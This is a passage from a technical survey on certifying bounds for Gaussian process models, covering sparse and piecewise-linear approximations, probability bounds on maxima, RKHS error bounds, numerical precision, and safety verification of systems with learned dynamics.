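Here k_u is the column of the M kernel values k(x, u_j), and β and Q depend on all N measurements. In the standard approximations Q is positive semi-definite, so the program for the upper variance bound stays convex. The earlier methods for bounding a weighted sum and a quadratic form apply with M in place of N.

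With 100 inducing points and ten inputs, the quadratic program shrinks from 12,010 variables to 1,210, and the lower bound needs 201 linear programs instead of 2,001. By the cubic formula, the upper bound takes about 1,000 times less computation. Fitting the model takes roughly N M² operations instead of N³. Patanè and colleagues observed that sparse GPs can, for the same reason, significantly reduce the time their method needs.

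They tested three such approximations on the two image problems, with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points drawn at random from them:

- The deterministic training conditional (DTC) assumes that the function's values at the inducing points fix its values at the training inputs exactly.
- The fully independent training conditional (FIC) treats the uncertainty that remains at each training input as extra independent noise.
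- The variational method (VAR) chooses the distribution over the inducing values that comes closest to the full posterior.

Accuracy rose with more training or inducing points, by about 2 percentage points on the digits and 6 on the clothing. With FIC and VAR, robustness generally improved with more training images. With DTC, robustness fell slightly on the digits and stayed level on the clothing. The number of inducing points affected robustness much less than the number of training images did. VAR became numerically unstable above 2,500 images. The noise added to stabilise it also made the models less robust, which partly explains VAR's results above that size.

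Every certificate in this experiment applies to the sparse model. The two-point example shows how far the sparse model can be from the full GP. With a single inducing point at 0.5, between the training inputs 0 and 1, DTC gives a mean of 1.0648 exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) and a variance of 1 − 0.9397 exp(−(x − 0.5)²).

| Quantity | Full GP | Sparse GP (DTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the mean over [0, 0.5] | 0.9414 to 1.0343 | 0.9397 to 1.0648 |
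| Largest deviation from the mean at 0 | 0.0929 | 0.1251 |
| Variance at 0 | 0.0869 | 0.2682 |
| Variance at 0.5 | 0.0873 | 0.0603 |

The full GP satisfies the requirement that the mean stay within 0.1 of its value at 0, but the sparse GP violates it. At x = 0.5, the sparse variance is about 30% lower than the full GP's, so even a valid upper bound of 0.061 on the sparse variance around that point would understate the full GP's uncertainty. FIC overestimates the variance at this point, giving 0.171.

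None of this matters if the sparse model is used to make the decisions, because the certificate then covers the right function. If the full GP is used, the user must bound the difference between the two models and add it to the certified bound. This is straightforward for the mean, because m − m̃ is a weighted sum of N + M kernel values, which the sign rule bounds in time proportional to N + M. A looser bound on the difference, σ_f times the RKHS norm of m − m̃, holds at every input. In the example this bound is 0.186, while the actual difference on [0, 0.5] is at most 0.031.

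The variance of an ordinary GP fitted to a subset of the data is an upper bound on the full GP's variance without correction, because dropping data never lowers the variance. The DTC variance is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because DTC uses all the data but ignores the uncertainty in the function values at the training inputs given the inducing variables.

### Replacing the kernel

Simplifying the kernel can also make the search faster. *Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Acquisition Functions Using a Piecewise-Linear Kernel Approximation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the kernel's curve, as a function of the scaled distance r, with straight segments that join points on the curve. Commercial solvers handle such functions well, and minimising the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation becomes a quadratic program with on-off variables that select the segments.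 The method places more segments where the curve bends strongly and uses 7d segments per training point, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 training points and four inputs, that makes 2,800 on-off variables.

The segments differ from the curve by at most 0.022 σ_f² for the squared exponential kernel and 0.025 σ_f² for Matérn-3/2. But the solver finds the optimum of the approximate model, and a small kernel error can become a large prediction error. Xie and colleagues also use the approximate kernel in the training matrix, which changes the weights.

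The low-noise example, with training inputs 0 and 0.1, outputs 1 and 1.1 and a noise variance of 0.0001, shows how approximating the kernel can produce a false bound. For a one-dimensional input, the method places its first breakpoints at distances of 0, 0.414 and 0.828. The approximate kernel at distance 0.1 is then 0.9802, while the true value is 0.9950. That difference of 0.015 changes the weights from −9.30 and 10.35 to −1.98 and 3.04. Over [0, 0.5], the approximate mean has its maximum of 1.0997 at x = 0.1, but the true mean reaches 1.3495 at x = 0.5. A solver that maximised the approximate mean exactly would therefore report a proven maximum that is 0.25 too low.

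To obtain a certificate for the original GP, the user can keep the exact weights α and approximate only the kernel values k(x, x_i). If the kernel error is at most e, the error in the mean is at most e Σ_i |α_i|, and widening the computed bounds by this amount makes them valid. The correction is 0.026 in the original two-point example and 0.43 in the low-noise example, where the true range is only 0.35 wide. Using four times as many segments would cut the error to about a sixteenth but require four times as many on-off variables. PALM-Mean needs no correction because it follows the sign rule, which keeps every segment on the side of the kernel that makes the bound valid.

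Xie and colleagues use the approximation to choose experiments, where it is easier to defend. Their method evaluates the candidate points with the exact formula, keeps the best one and improves it with a few steps of gradient descent. The recommended experiment is therefore good under the original GP even if the solver's optimal value is not a bound for that GP. They also analyse how much the approximation can worsen the results over a series of experiments. That analysis concerns the quality of the chosen points, whereas a safety claim about every input in a region needs the corrected bound.

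## From ranges over a region to probabilities and to the true function

Going from a certified range to a safety claim about the true function takes two steps. The first is a probability argument about functions drawn from the model, and the second relies on assumptions about the true function.

### A 95% band at each point

The interval m(x) ± 1.96 √v(x) contains f(x) with 95% probability at any one input x. The probability that it contains f at every input of T at once is lower. Cardelli and colleagues illustrate this with ten independent points that are each safe with probability 0.85. All ten are safe with probability 0.85¹⁰, about 0.197.

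If the values at different points are positively correlated, the joint probability is at least as high as it would be if they were independent. If the ten values always moved together, the joint probability would stay at 0.85. GP values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, so the joint probability for a small region is much closer to the pointwise probability, but finding out how close requires a calculation.

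### The largest value of a random function

The function exceeds a limit somewhere in T exactly when its maximum over T exceeds the limit. The maximum of a GP has a known distribution only in a few special cases, so Cardelli and colleagues bound it with two classical results.

The Borell-TIS inequality concerns a GP g with mean zero. Let M be its maximum over T, E[M] the average of that maximum, and σ² the largest variance of g in T. For every u > 0,

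P(M > E[M] + u) ≤ exp(−u² / (2σ²))

Once E[M] is subtracted, the maximum of infinitely many Gaussian values therefore has a tail about as thin as that of the value with the largest variance.

Dudley's entropy integral bounds E[M] using the kernel distance of the posterior, which is the root mean squared difference between the values of g at two inputs. N(z) is the number of balls of radius z, in this distance, needed to cover T. E[M] is at most 12 times the integral of √(ln N(z)) over all scales z. The bound depends on N(z) because a process can reach a high maximum only if T contains many points whose values are nearly independent, and N(z) counts such points at scale z.

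Cardelli and colleagues apply both results to the difference between f(x) and f(x₀), where x₀ is a test input in T. Suppose T is a cube with p inputs and side a. Define

η = δ − [m(x₀) − min m] − 12 ∫ √(p ln(1 + √p C a / z)) dz

where the minimum is over T and z runs from 0 to half the largest posterior kernel distance between two points of T. C is a number such that this distance is never more than C times the ordinary distance. If η is positive, the probability that f falls more than δ below f(x₀) anywhere in T is at most exp(−η²/(2ξ)), where ξ is the largest variance of f(x) − f(x₀).

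The certified lower bound on the mean gives the second term, and the convex program for the variance of a difference gives ξ. By the triangle inequality, the largest kernel distance is at most 2√ξ. Cardelli and colleagues compute C from the prior kernel, because conditioning on data never increases the distance. For the squared exponential kernel with one lengthscale, this gives C = σ_f/ℓ.

Their appendix has two misprints that would affect an implementation. The exponent in the Borell-TIS inequality is missing its minus sign, and the limit on the kernel distance is printed as 2ξ instead of 2√ξ. In the two-point example with x₀ = 0, ξ is 0.0708, so the printed limit is 0.142, which is less than the actual distance of 0.266 between the two ends of T.

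For n outputs, the theorem bounds the probability that the absolute changes sum to more than δ. It adds the probabilities that each output changes by more than δ/n in one direction, then doubles the total to cover both directions. With ten outputs, the limit for each is δ/10, even if one output causes nearly all the change.

### Working through the two-point example

A function f drawn from the posterior violates the requirement f < 1.8 at x = 0.5 with probability 0.0048, so it violates the requirement somewhere in T = [0, 0.5] with probability at least 0.0048.

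The certified upper bound on the mean is 1.0361, which leaves a margin of 0.7639. Even with the exact largest kernel distance, 0.266, Dudley's integral gives an upper bound of 2.46 on the expected maximum. This is more than three times the margin, so the theorem gives no bound.

The bound is loose because of the general constant 12, which a simpler argument avoids when there is only one input. The centred function g = f − m can rise above g(0) only by having a positive slope. The slope is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most σ_f/ℓ = 1, so the average of its positive part is at most 0.399. Over a length of 0.5, the expected maximum of g is therefore at most 0.1995. This leaves u = 0.5644, and with the certified variance of 0.138 the Borell-TIS inequality bounds the probability of a violation by 0.315.

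Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) use a sharper form of the inequality in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*. They replace the average of M with its median, and the right-hand side becomes 1 − Φ(u/σ), the tail of an ordinary Gaussian. The median of such a maximum is never above its average, so the limit of 0.1995 still applies. The probability bound in the example falls from 0.315 to 0.064. Splitting T once lowers the certified variance to 0.100 and the probability bound to 0.037, still about eight times the lower limit of 0.0048.

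### Tests of the theorem

Cardelli and colleagues tested their bound on a regression problem with two inputs. They trained a GP with a squared exponential kernel on 128 samples of a noisy quadratic function, and examined a square of side 0.2 around each of two test points, the origin and (3, 3). At the origin the mean has a saddle point and the variance is nearly flat. At (3, 3) the mean changes quickly and the variance is high. They computed the bound for allowances δ between 0 and 0.2.

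The bounds were always higher at (3, 3), as they should be. Cardelli and colleagues compared the bounds with the fraction of violations in their sampling test on a grid of 2,025 points. Both curves fell exponentially as δ grew, but the gap between them was wider at (3, 3) than at the origin. Cardelli and colleagues explain that a higher variance generally loosens the bound, and that the over-approximated constants loosen it further.

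Such a test misses violations between grid points and also has sampling error. Finding no violation in 10,000 sampled functions is still consistent with a violation probability of 0.03%.

They then applied the theorem to images of handwritten digits, using a model trained on 1,000 images that treated classification as regression on the class labels. For three test images, they selected 14 patches with a standard detector of salient features and let the pixels of one patch at a time vary by up to 0.05 or 0.15. They studied the chance that the score of the correct class drops by more than δ.

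With the larger change, the bound nearly doubled for some patches and barely moved for others. The order of the patches also changed, so a patch that was safer than another at 0.05 could be less safe at 0.15. A defender who tests only one perturbation size can therefore focus on the wrong part of the image. The detector's ranking of the patches showed no clear relation to their robustness. These figures are upper bounds, so some of the differences between patches may arise because some bounds are looser than others.

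### Sharper bounds on the maximum

The theorem combines the worst mean in T with the worst variance in T, although they may occur at different inputs. Tebbe and colleagues avoid this by rescaling. For a limit c above the mean, f(x) exceeds c exactly when

(f(x) − m(x)) / (c − m(x)) > 1

The left side is a GP with mean zero, so the inequality applies directly, with the largest value of √v/(c − m) as the standard deviation. In the two-point example with c = 1.8, this value is 0.386, at x = 0.5. Using the separately certified extremes of m and v gives 0.486.

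Tebbe and colleagues developed the method for choosing experiments along a path, such as a ramp in engine speed and fuel pressure that must keep the pressure within a limit. On a test function with 21 training points, the median form stayed close to an estimate from a million samples, while the two forms with exponential tails were much too high for rare events. Estimating a median takes far fewer samples than estimating a rare probability by counting. In one test, their algorithm completed up to 6.5 times as many experiments as plain sampling did in the same time.

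They estimate the median itself from samples at finitely many points along the path, so their result has a sampling error, which they control, and does not cover the path between those points. Certifying a whole region requires a proven upper bound on the expected maximum.

Liu and Kok compute such a limit by chaining, the technique behind Dudley's integral. They build a sequence of finer and finer finite subsets T₀, T₁, T₂, … of T and approximate each point by its nearest neighbour in each subset. The value at a point then equals the value at a single starting point plus a chain of small corrections. The limit on the expected maximum is proportional to

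(1 + √2) max Σ_n 2^(n/2) d(t, T_n)

where the maximum is over all points t and d(t, T_n) is the kernel distance from t to the nearest point of T_n. The textbook version multiplies this by e^(9/2), or about 90. Liu and Kok replace the constant by an integral in which no probability may exceed 1, and this integral is only about 2.15.

They also propose a shorter distance for the squared exponential kernel to tighten the bound further, but a certificate should not use it. The proof needs the ordinary kernel distance between two points to be at most the sum of the shorter distances through a third, and this can fail. With unit lengthscale and signal variance, the ordinary distance from 0 to 1 is 0.887, while the shorter distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.696. The version with the ordinary distance avoids this problem. It uses the prior kernel, so it also holds for the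 centred posterior, but the data do not tighten it.

A different use of Borell-TIS gives a band that holds over the whole region. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) divides the centred process by a slightly enlarged standard deviation, so that its variance is never above 1. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the true value is within β of these enlarged standard deviations of the mean everywhere in the region, where β is the expected maximum of the scaled process plus √(2 ln(1/Δ)). For Δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 2.45.

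### Assumptions about the true function

Everything so far treats f as a random draw from the posterior. But the pressure in an engine is a fixed function, and an engineer wants to know how far the posterior mean can be from it.

The standard assumption about the true function is a bound on its RKHS norm. This conflicts with assuming that the function is drawn from the GP when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, because such a draw then has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one. Assuming a finite norm therefore means assuming that the function is smoother than samples from the GP.

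Suppose that ‖f‖ ≤ B and that measurement i has error ε_i. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights w = S k_x. The prediction error then splits into two parts:

f(x) − m(x) = [f(x) − Σ_i w_i f(x_i)] − Σ_i w_i ε_i

The bracket is the error these weights would give on noise-free data. By the same argument as for the kernel distance, it is at most B √(v(x) − σ_n² |w|²). The second part depends on the noise, and papers differ mainly in how they bound it.

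Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, collect bounds of the form

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β √v(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ

The tightest one they list, which follows from a 2012 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, has

β = B + (R/σ_n) √(ln det(I + K/σ_n²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R describes the noise: its tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that always stays within ±R qualifies. The determinant grows with the amount of data and with its spread. (Their main formula has twice the logarithm of the determinant, which is valid but looser, and the calculation below it has the version given here.)

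Combining this with certified ranges is simple. If L and U bound the mean over T and V is an upper bound on the variance, then for every x in T

L − β √V ≤ f(x) ≤ U + β √V

The error bound holds at all inputs simultaneously, so the probability δ is counted only once. A user can certify a thousand boxes, or keep splitting T, without lowering the confidence.

In the two-point example, suppose that the noise is independent with mean zero and never exceeds 0.2, and that B = 2 and δ = 0.05. Then β = 2 + 0.632 × 3.229 = 4.04, and with V = 0.138 the upper limit on f over T is 2.54. This limit is looser than the one that holds without any data, because a function with norm at most 2 never exceeds 2 under this kernel.

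Far from the data, the formula makes the band too wide for a different reason. The standard deviation approaches 1, so the band is ±4.04, even though the weights are almost zero and the noise hardly matters. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates out the noise part and multiplies only that part by a confidence factor. Its band shrinks there to ±2 plus a small term.

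That term comes from the 2019 grid argument of Lederer and colleagues, which Teutsch and colleagues adapt, so the factor depends only on the logarithm of the number of grid points. In simulations with up to 1,000 data points, one to three inputs and a 99.9% confidence level, Teutsch and colleagues' band was always narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's, and the difference in width grew with the number of inputs. An older bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe was up to 7.5% narrower than theirs when there were few data points, but its factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements.

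Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise with heavier tails. If only the noise variance is known, the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points. For a million grid points and a 99.9% confidence level, it is about 45,000, compared with 6.65 for Gaussian noise. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful in practice, so they suggest settling for a guarantee at single points.

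### Noise with hard limits

When the noise has a known hard limit, the error bound needs no probability. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* asks for the largest value that any function could take at x, given that its norm is at most B and that it fits every measurement to within the noise limit. The answer again has the form of a GP band. If measurement i has an error of at most Γ_i, then for any positive numbers s_1, …, s_N,

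|f(x) − m_s(x)| ≤ β_s √v_s(x), with β_s² = B² + Σ_i Γ_i²/s_i² − yᵀ (K + diag(s_i²))⁻¹ y

Here m_s and v_s are the posterior mean and variance of a GP with noise variance s_i² at measurement i. The s_i² are free parameters rather than descriptions of the actual noise, and choosing them well for each x makes the bound as tight as the assumptions allow.

This suits certification over a region because every choice of s gives a valid bound, so an optimiser that stops early still returns a sound result. A user can fix one s for a whole box, certify the ranges of m_s and v_s over it using the methods from earlier sections, and choose a new s after each split. The noise may be biased, correlated or even chosen by an adversary, as long as it stays within the limits.

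In the two-point example, s_i² stays at 0.1, the model's own noise variance. With B = 2 and Γ_i = 0.2, β_s² = 4 + 0.8 − 1.172, so β_s = 1.90. If the norm and noise limits are right, the true function f lies between 0.23 and 1.74 everywhere in T, so f itself, and not only the model's mean, stays below 1.8.

The paper tests the bound on a simulated drone whose unexplained acceleration depends on its tilt angle. Wind disturbs the measurements by at most 4.0 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Some methods can use this elliptical limit, while others must use a limit of 4.0 in every direction. In the table, a looseness of 0 means the best possible bound, and 1 means the bound from the norm alone, without data.

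| Method | Noise limit | Looseness, 100 points | Seconds | Looseness, 1,000 points | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact convex program | ellipse | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 303 |
| New bound, 100 gradient steps | ellipse | 0.00 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| Exact convex program | 4.0 everywhere | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 34 |
| Earlier iterative method | 4.0 everywhere | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| Earlier closed formula | 4.0 everywhere | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

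All figures are averages. With 100 points, the gradient method is slower than the exact program. With 1,000 points, it is about 60 times as fast, but its bound is somewhat loose because it had not converged after 100 steps. The closed formula is by far the fastest, but it closes only about 30% of the gap between the bound without data and the best possible one.

### When the hyperparameters are wrong

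Halving the lengthscale in the two-point example raises the variance at x = 0.5 from 0.087 to 0.404, so the standard deviation more than doubles. The data are the same, and two measurements are not enough to determine which lengthscale is right.

Jakkala, Wakulicz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* that the posterior variance is a lower bound on the expected squared error when the true hyperparameters are known. When the hyperparameters have to be estimated during a robot's mission, the bound may be loose or fail.

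One remedy is to certify a set of models instead of one. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the hyperparameters from the data and derives an error bound that holds for all hyperparameters in that region. The method covers common kernels that depend only on distance and does not require the user to guess limits for the hyperparameters beforehand. In regression benchmarks, its bound did better than the bounds from an ordinary GP and from a GP that averages over hyperparameters.

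For the squared exponential kernel, a user unsure of the lengthscale can also deliberately choose one that is too short. A function in the RKHS for lengthscale ℓ also belongs to the RKHS for any shorter lengthscale ℓ′, and its norm grows by at most a factor of (ℓ/ℓ′)^(p/2), where p is the number of inputs. Halving the lengthscale therefore multiplies B by at most 1.41 with one input but by up to 32 with ten, so this caution can make the bounds much wider when there are many inputs.

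### When the norm is a guess

The error bounds all need B, a limit on the RKHS norm, and engineers rarely have a way to find it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that there is currently no way to derive such a limit from typical engineering knowledge. Unlike a maximum slope or force, which has a physical meaning, the norm combines size and roughness at all scales into one number.

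SafeOpt is an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a machine while trying never to test an unsafe one. Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced β with a heuristic value, which voids the guarantee. In experiments, setting the norm limit too low led to significant safety violations.

Data can refute a guess for the norm limit B but cannot confirm it. If β_s² in the formula for bounded noise is negative for any s, then no function satisfies both the norm limit and the noise limits, so at least one of these limits is wrong. In the two-point example with s_i² = 0.1, this happens for B below 0.61. A larger B always passes the test, but the function's true norm could still exceed it, because the function could have a sharp bump where there are no measurements.

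*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm instead. It draws random functions from the RKHS and uses their norms to derive a value that exceeds the true norm with high probability. The guarantee requires the norm of the true function to follow the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. This is still an assumption about the unknown function, though it may be easier to judge than a single value for the norm.

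Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm LoSBO replaces the norm in the safety argument with a limit on the function's slope. If the slope is at most G and a measurement y_i at x_i has an error of at most Γ, then f(x) is at most y_i + Γ + G |x − x_i|. In the two-point example with G = 1 and Γ = 0.2, f stays below 1.7 on T, slightly better than the limit of 1.74 from the norm. The slope limit can be wrong too, but an engineer can often argue for it from physics. It makes less use of the data than the norm does, because each measurement limits the function separately.

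### Ill-conditioned kernel matrices

The weights α and the matrix S come from solving linear systems with the matrix K + σ_n² I. If training inputs lie close together and the noise is low, K + σ_n² I is nearly singular, and small numerical errors become large errors in the solution. Lengthscales that are long compared with the spacing of the data have the same effect, as *The Danger of Double Precision* (2026) points out for the squared exponential kernel.

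Software usually solves the equations by a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. The same paper cites a criterion by Demmel for when this succeeds. For an n × n matrix scaled to have ones on its diagonal, the factorisation is sure to succeed if the smallest eigenvalue exceeds about n² times the relative rounding error, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. With 1,000 points, a noise variance above roughly 10⁻¹⁰ of the signal variance is therefore enough.

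A successful computation can still be inaccurate. *A Framework for Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy* (2014), which analyzes Gaussian process emulation, uses a standard lemma that multiplies the relative error in the inputs by about twice the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With 1,000 points, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 10⁻⁶, the condition number can reach 10⁹. A relative error of 10⁻¹³ in the matrix could then change the weights by 0.02%, which matters if the weights are large and nearly cancel.

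Whether this harms a certificate depends on which function the certificate covers. If the deployed controller or design tool predicts with the stored weights, the certificate should use them too, and it then covers the right function however the weights arose. The error bounds against the true function refer to the exact posterior mean, but the user can bound the error in the computed mean afterwards. Let α̂ be the computed weights and ρ = y − (K + σ_n² I) α̂ their residual. No eigenvalue of K + σ_n² I is below σ_n², so the computed mean differs from the exact one by at most |k_x| |ρ| / σ_n². With 1,000 points, |ρ| = 10⁻¹² and the same noise variance of 10⁻⁶, this limit is about 0.00003, and widening the certified bounds by that amount makes them valid for the exact mean.

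The usual fix for ill-conditioning is to add a small constant to the diagonal of K, which amounts to assuming more noise. This changes the model, and a certificate for the new model does not cover the old one. The bounded-noise formula still gives a valid bound on f after this change, because it holds for any noise variances s_i².

### Rounding error and solver tolerance

Proofs about the formulas assume real arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) points out that bounds proved for real arithmetic can be unsound in floating-point arithmetic. The warning also applies to bounds on the posterior mean, because it is a weighted sum of kernel values, like the sum support vector machines use to predict.

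Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they grow with the size of the weights. When 1,000 terms are added, the error can be about 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is a million, the error can be about 10⁻⁷. This is negligible for a gap of 0.1, but a requirement that holds by less than 10⁻⁷ would remain unproved.

The remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every operation in a lower bound down and every operation in an upper bound up, so that rounding can only loosen the result. The verifier for support vector machines does this with a standard C function. Library routines for the exponential have their own errors, so a kernel bound needs either a routine with a proven error limit or an extra margin. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) applies the same idea to neural networks by storing an interval for each coefficient. It also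 allows for the different orders in which a graphics processor may add numbers. This doubled the memory and more than doubled the number of operations.

A further safeguard is to prove the numerical software correct. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Roux's proof of an error bound for floating-point Cholesky factorisation, which Roux used to check that a matrix is positive definite. The convex program for the variance requires S to be positive definite. The survey also covers LAProof, a library of computer-checked error bounds for inner products and matrix products.

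Solver tolerance can cause larger errors than rounding, and it can make the upper bound on the variance invalid. This bound is the prior variance minus the smallest value of rᵀ S r. A solver stops close to the minimum, so the value it reports is usually slightly too high, which makes the bound slightly too low. Solvers also accept points that violate the constraints slightly, often by about 10⁻⁶. In bounds on the mean, the weights multiply this violation, so weights that add up to 100,000 could turn it into an error of 0.1.

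The program can use the solver's approximate r only to compute w = S r, then apply the fixed-weight bound from the section on the variance, which is valid for any w. If the solver or S is inaccurate, the bound is looser but still valid. In the two-point example, the solver's r of (0.9353, 0.7412) gives w = (0.688, 0.295) and a bound of 0.138, the same as the program's optimum. The only extra work is one more pass through the data.

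The linear programs in the lower variance bound allow a similar check. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid bound on the original optimum. If the solver's approximate dual solution satisfies those constraints, evaluating the dual objective there with directed rounding gives a proven bound.

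## Certifying control systems whose dynamics are learned

A controller acts repeatedly, so an error in a learned model can carry a machine further off course at every step. Let x be the machine's state, such as its position and velocity, and let f(x, a) be its state one time step after the controller takes action a. When there is no formula for f, engineers record transitions and fit a GP to each coordinate of the next state. They then want to prove that the machine stays inside a safe set for ten steps, or a thousand. Bounds on the mean and variance over a region are enough for the first step. The state then lies somewhere in a new region, and the second step has to start from there.

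### From boxes to transition probabilities

Jackson and colleagues divide the safe set into boxes and bound the probability of moving from each box to every other. They add one state for everything outside the safe set and treat it as impossible to leave, so a system that leaves the safe set and returns still counts as unsafe. The method has four steps for each box q and each action.

1. Branch and bound encloses the posterior mean over q. The enclosure, called the image of q, contains every next state that the model predicts from q.
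2. A similar search gives the largest posterior standard deviation s over q.
3. An error bound of the kind described in the previous section keeps f within ε = β(δ) s of the mean throughout q, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Comparing the image with a target box q′ gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving from q to q′.

If the image lies inside q′ and at least ε from its edges, the next state is in q′ whenever the error bound holds, so the probability of reaching q′ is at least 1 − δ. If the image lies outside q′ by at least ε, the probability is at most δ. If the image crosses an edge of q′, the bounds are 0 and 1, which are uninformative. With several coordinates, the product of their separate probabilities replaces 1 − δ. Increasing ε reduces δ, so Jackson and colleagues set ε to the full distance between the image and the edge.

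The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions whose transition probabilities are known only to ranges.

Suppose the two-point model predicts the next state of a one-dimensional system whose safe set, [−0.5, 2.5], is cut into six boxes of width 0.5. Assume an RKHS norm limit of B = 1 and independent, zero-mean noise of at most 0.2. The error factor from the previous section is then β(δ) = 1 + 0.632 √(4.43 + 2 ln(1/δ)). For the box [0, 0.5], the certified image is [0.9332, 1.0361] and s is at most 0.371.

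| Next state | Available ε | Probability range |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in [−0.5, 2.5] | 1.433 | 0.9997 to 1 |
| [−0.5, 0] | 0.933 | 0 to 0.53 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.433 | 0 to 1 |
| [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5] | none, the image crosses the edge | 0 to 1 |
| [1.5, 2] | 0.464 | 0 to 1 |
| [2, 2.5] | 0.964 | 0 to 0.38 |

The model shows that the state will almost certainly stay in the safe set for one step, but it gives almost no information about where in the set the state will land.

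### Safety over many steps

A recursion extends this to k steps. Let p_k(q) be a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for k steps from box q, with p_0 equal to 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside. Then

p_k(q) = min over actions a, min over θ, of Σ θ(q′) p_{k−1}(q′)

where θ runs over all probability distributions that respect the ranges for q and a. To find the worst θ, the algorithm sorts the next states by safety and gives each its lower limit. It then hands out the remaining probability from the least safe state upwards, filling each to its upper limit. Maximising instead of minimising gives an upper limit on the probability of staying safe.

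In the example, the one-step limit from [0, 0.5] is 0.9997, but the two-step limit is 0. The table allows all the probability to go to [1.5, 2], which is far from the data. The standard deviation there reaches 0.78, and the image comes within 0.935 of the edge of the safe set. To certify the next step from there, the error bound would need β to be 1.19 or less, but β is at least 2.33 for every δ. Finer boxes would hardly help, because two measurements are too few for a two-step certificate. At x = 0.5, the exact 95% error band is ±0.90 around a mean of 1.03, so f(0.5) could be as high as 1.93.

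For a required probability such as 95%, the two limits show which boxes meet it, which fail it and which are undecided because the threshold falls between the limits. The result assumes the worst action at every step, so it holds for any controller that chooses among these actions, including one that sees only noisy measurements of the state. For the same reason, the 2022 method checks controllers but does not design them.

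Jackson and colleagues assume that the system's motion has no random noise, so their probabilities express confidence in the error bound. The recursion still counts a possible failure at every step. A limit of 0.9997 per step falls to about 0.71 after 1,000 steps, and to 0 over an unlimited time. But the same fixed function acts at every step and the error bound covers all inputs at once, so the chance that the bound fails needs to be counted only once. One can therefore build a simpler certificate by fixing δ, enlarging every image by ε, and following all the boxes that the state could then reach. If none of these paths leaves the safe set, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − δ for each GP involved.

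### Case studies in two dimensions

*Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier version of the method that covers only safety. Its systems have two state variables, a safe set of [−4, 4]² and 1,000 training points. The safe set is divided into 1,024 boxes of side 0.25, and the same margin, ε = 0.12, applies to every transition.

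For three linear systems, the method certified that the probability of staying safe for ten steps was one, after rounding, for large parts of the safe set. When the controller could switch between two of these systems, the probability was still one for large parts after 1,000 steps. The guarantees were weaker for a nonlinear system whose states spiral slowly outwards, where only boxes around the origin had a guarantee after six steps. Some boxes had a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1, which gives no information about their safety.

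Reducing the margin ε shrank the guaranteed area until the lower limit was zero almost everywhere, because a small ε leaves little confidence in the error bound. But ε can't be too large either, because the method shrinks each target box by ε on every side. A box of side 0.25 disappears at ε = 0.125, and at ε = 0.12 only a square of side 0.01 remains. The lower limits for single target boxes were therefore nearly always zero, and the guarantees came from the limit on the probability of leaving the safe set. Choosing ε separately for each pair of boxes, as the 2022 version does, gave the narrowest probability ranges at every box size.

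The 2022 version also handles requirements such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. Its systems again have two state variables, now in [−2, 2]². For a linear system with a 95% requirement, 100 training points settled some boxes. With 500 and then 2,000 points, the settled areas grew closer to the result for known dynamics, but more slowly each time. Some boxes stay undecided even when the dynamics are known, because part of the box satisfies the requirement and part violates it. Jackson and colleagues map the undecided boxes but give no percentage for them.

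They timed a second linear system with 200 training points on an eight-core computer. Using more boxes narrowed the average probability range, with diminishing returns.

| Boxes | Images and error bounds (s) | Transition ranges (s) | Safety recursion (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15.9 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 257 | 62.4 | 0.61 | 0.018 |
| 1,025 | 347 | 8.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,601 | 482 | 20.0 | 0.23 |

Certifying the GP takes nearly all the computing time, about 0.3 seconds per box. The largest case, a nonlinear system with 2,000 training points and 16,384 boxes, took 91.2 hours, or 20 seconds per box. More data can loosen the bounds if the branch-and-bound depth stays fixed, because there are more kernel terms to sum.

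On the nonlinear system, the certified region grew as more steps were allowed for reaching the target. The undecided region was also larger with an unlimited horizon than with one step. Much of this increase comes from boxes that overlap their own images. The worst-case distribution can keep the state in such a box forever, so the lower bound on the probability of ever reaching the target is zero. Smaller boxes overlap their own images less often.

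### Two faulty formulas in the error term

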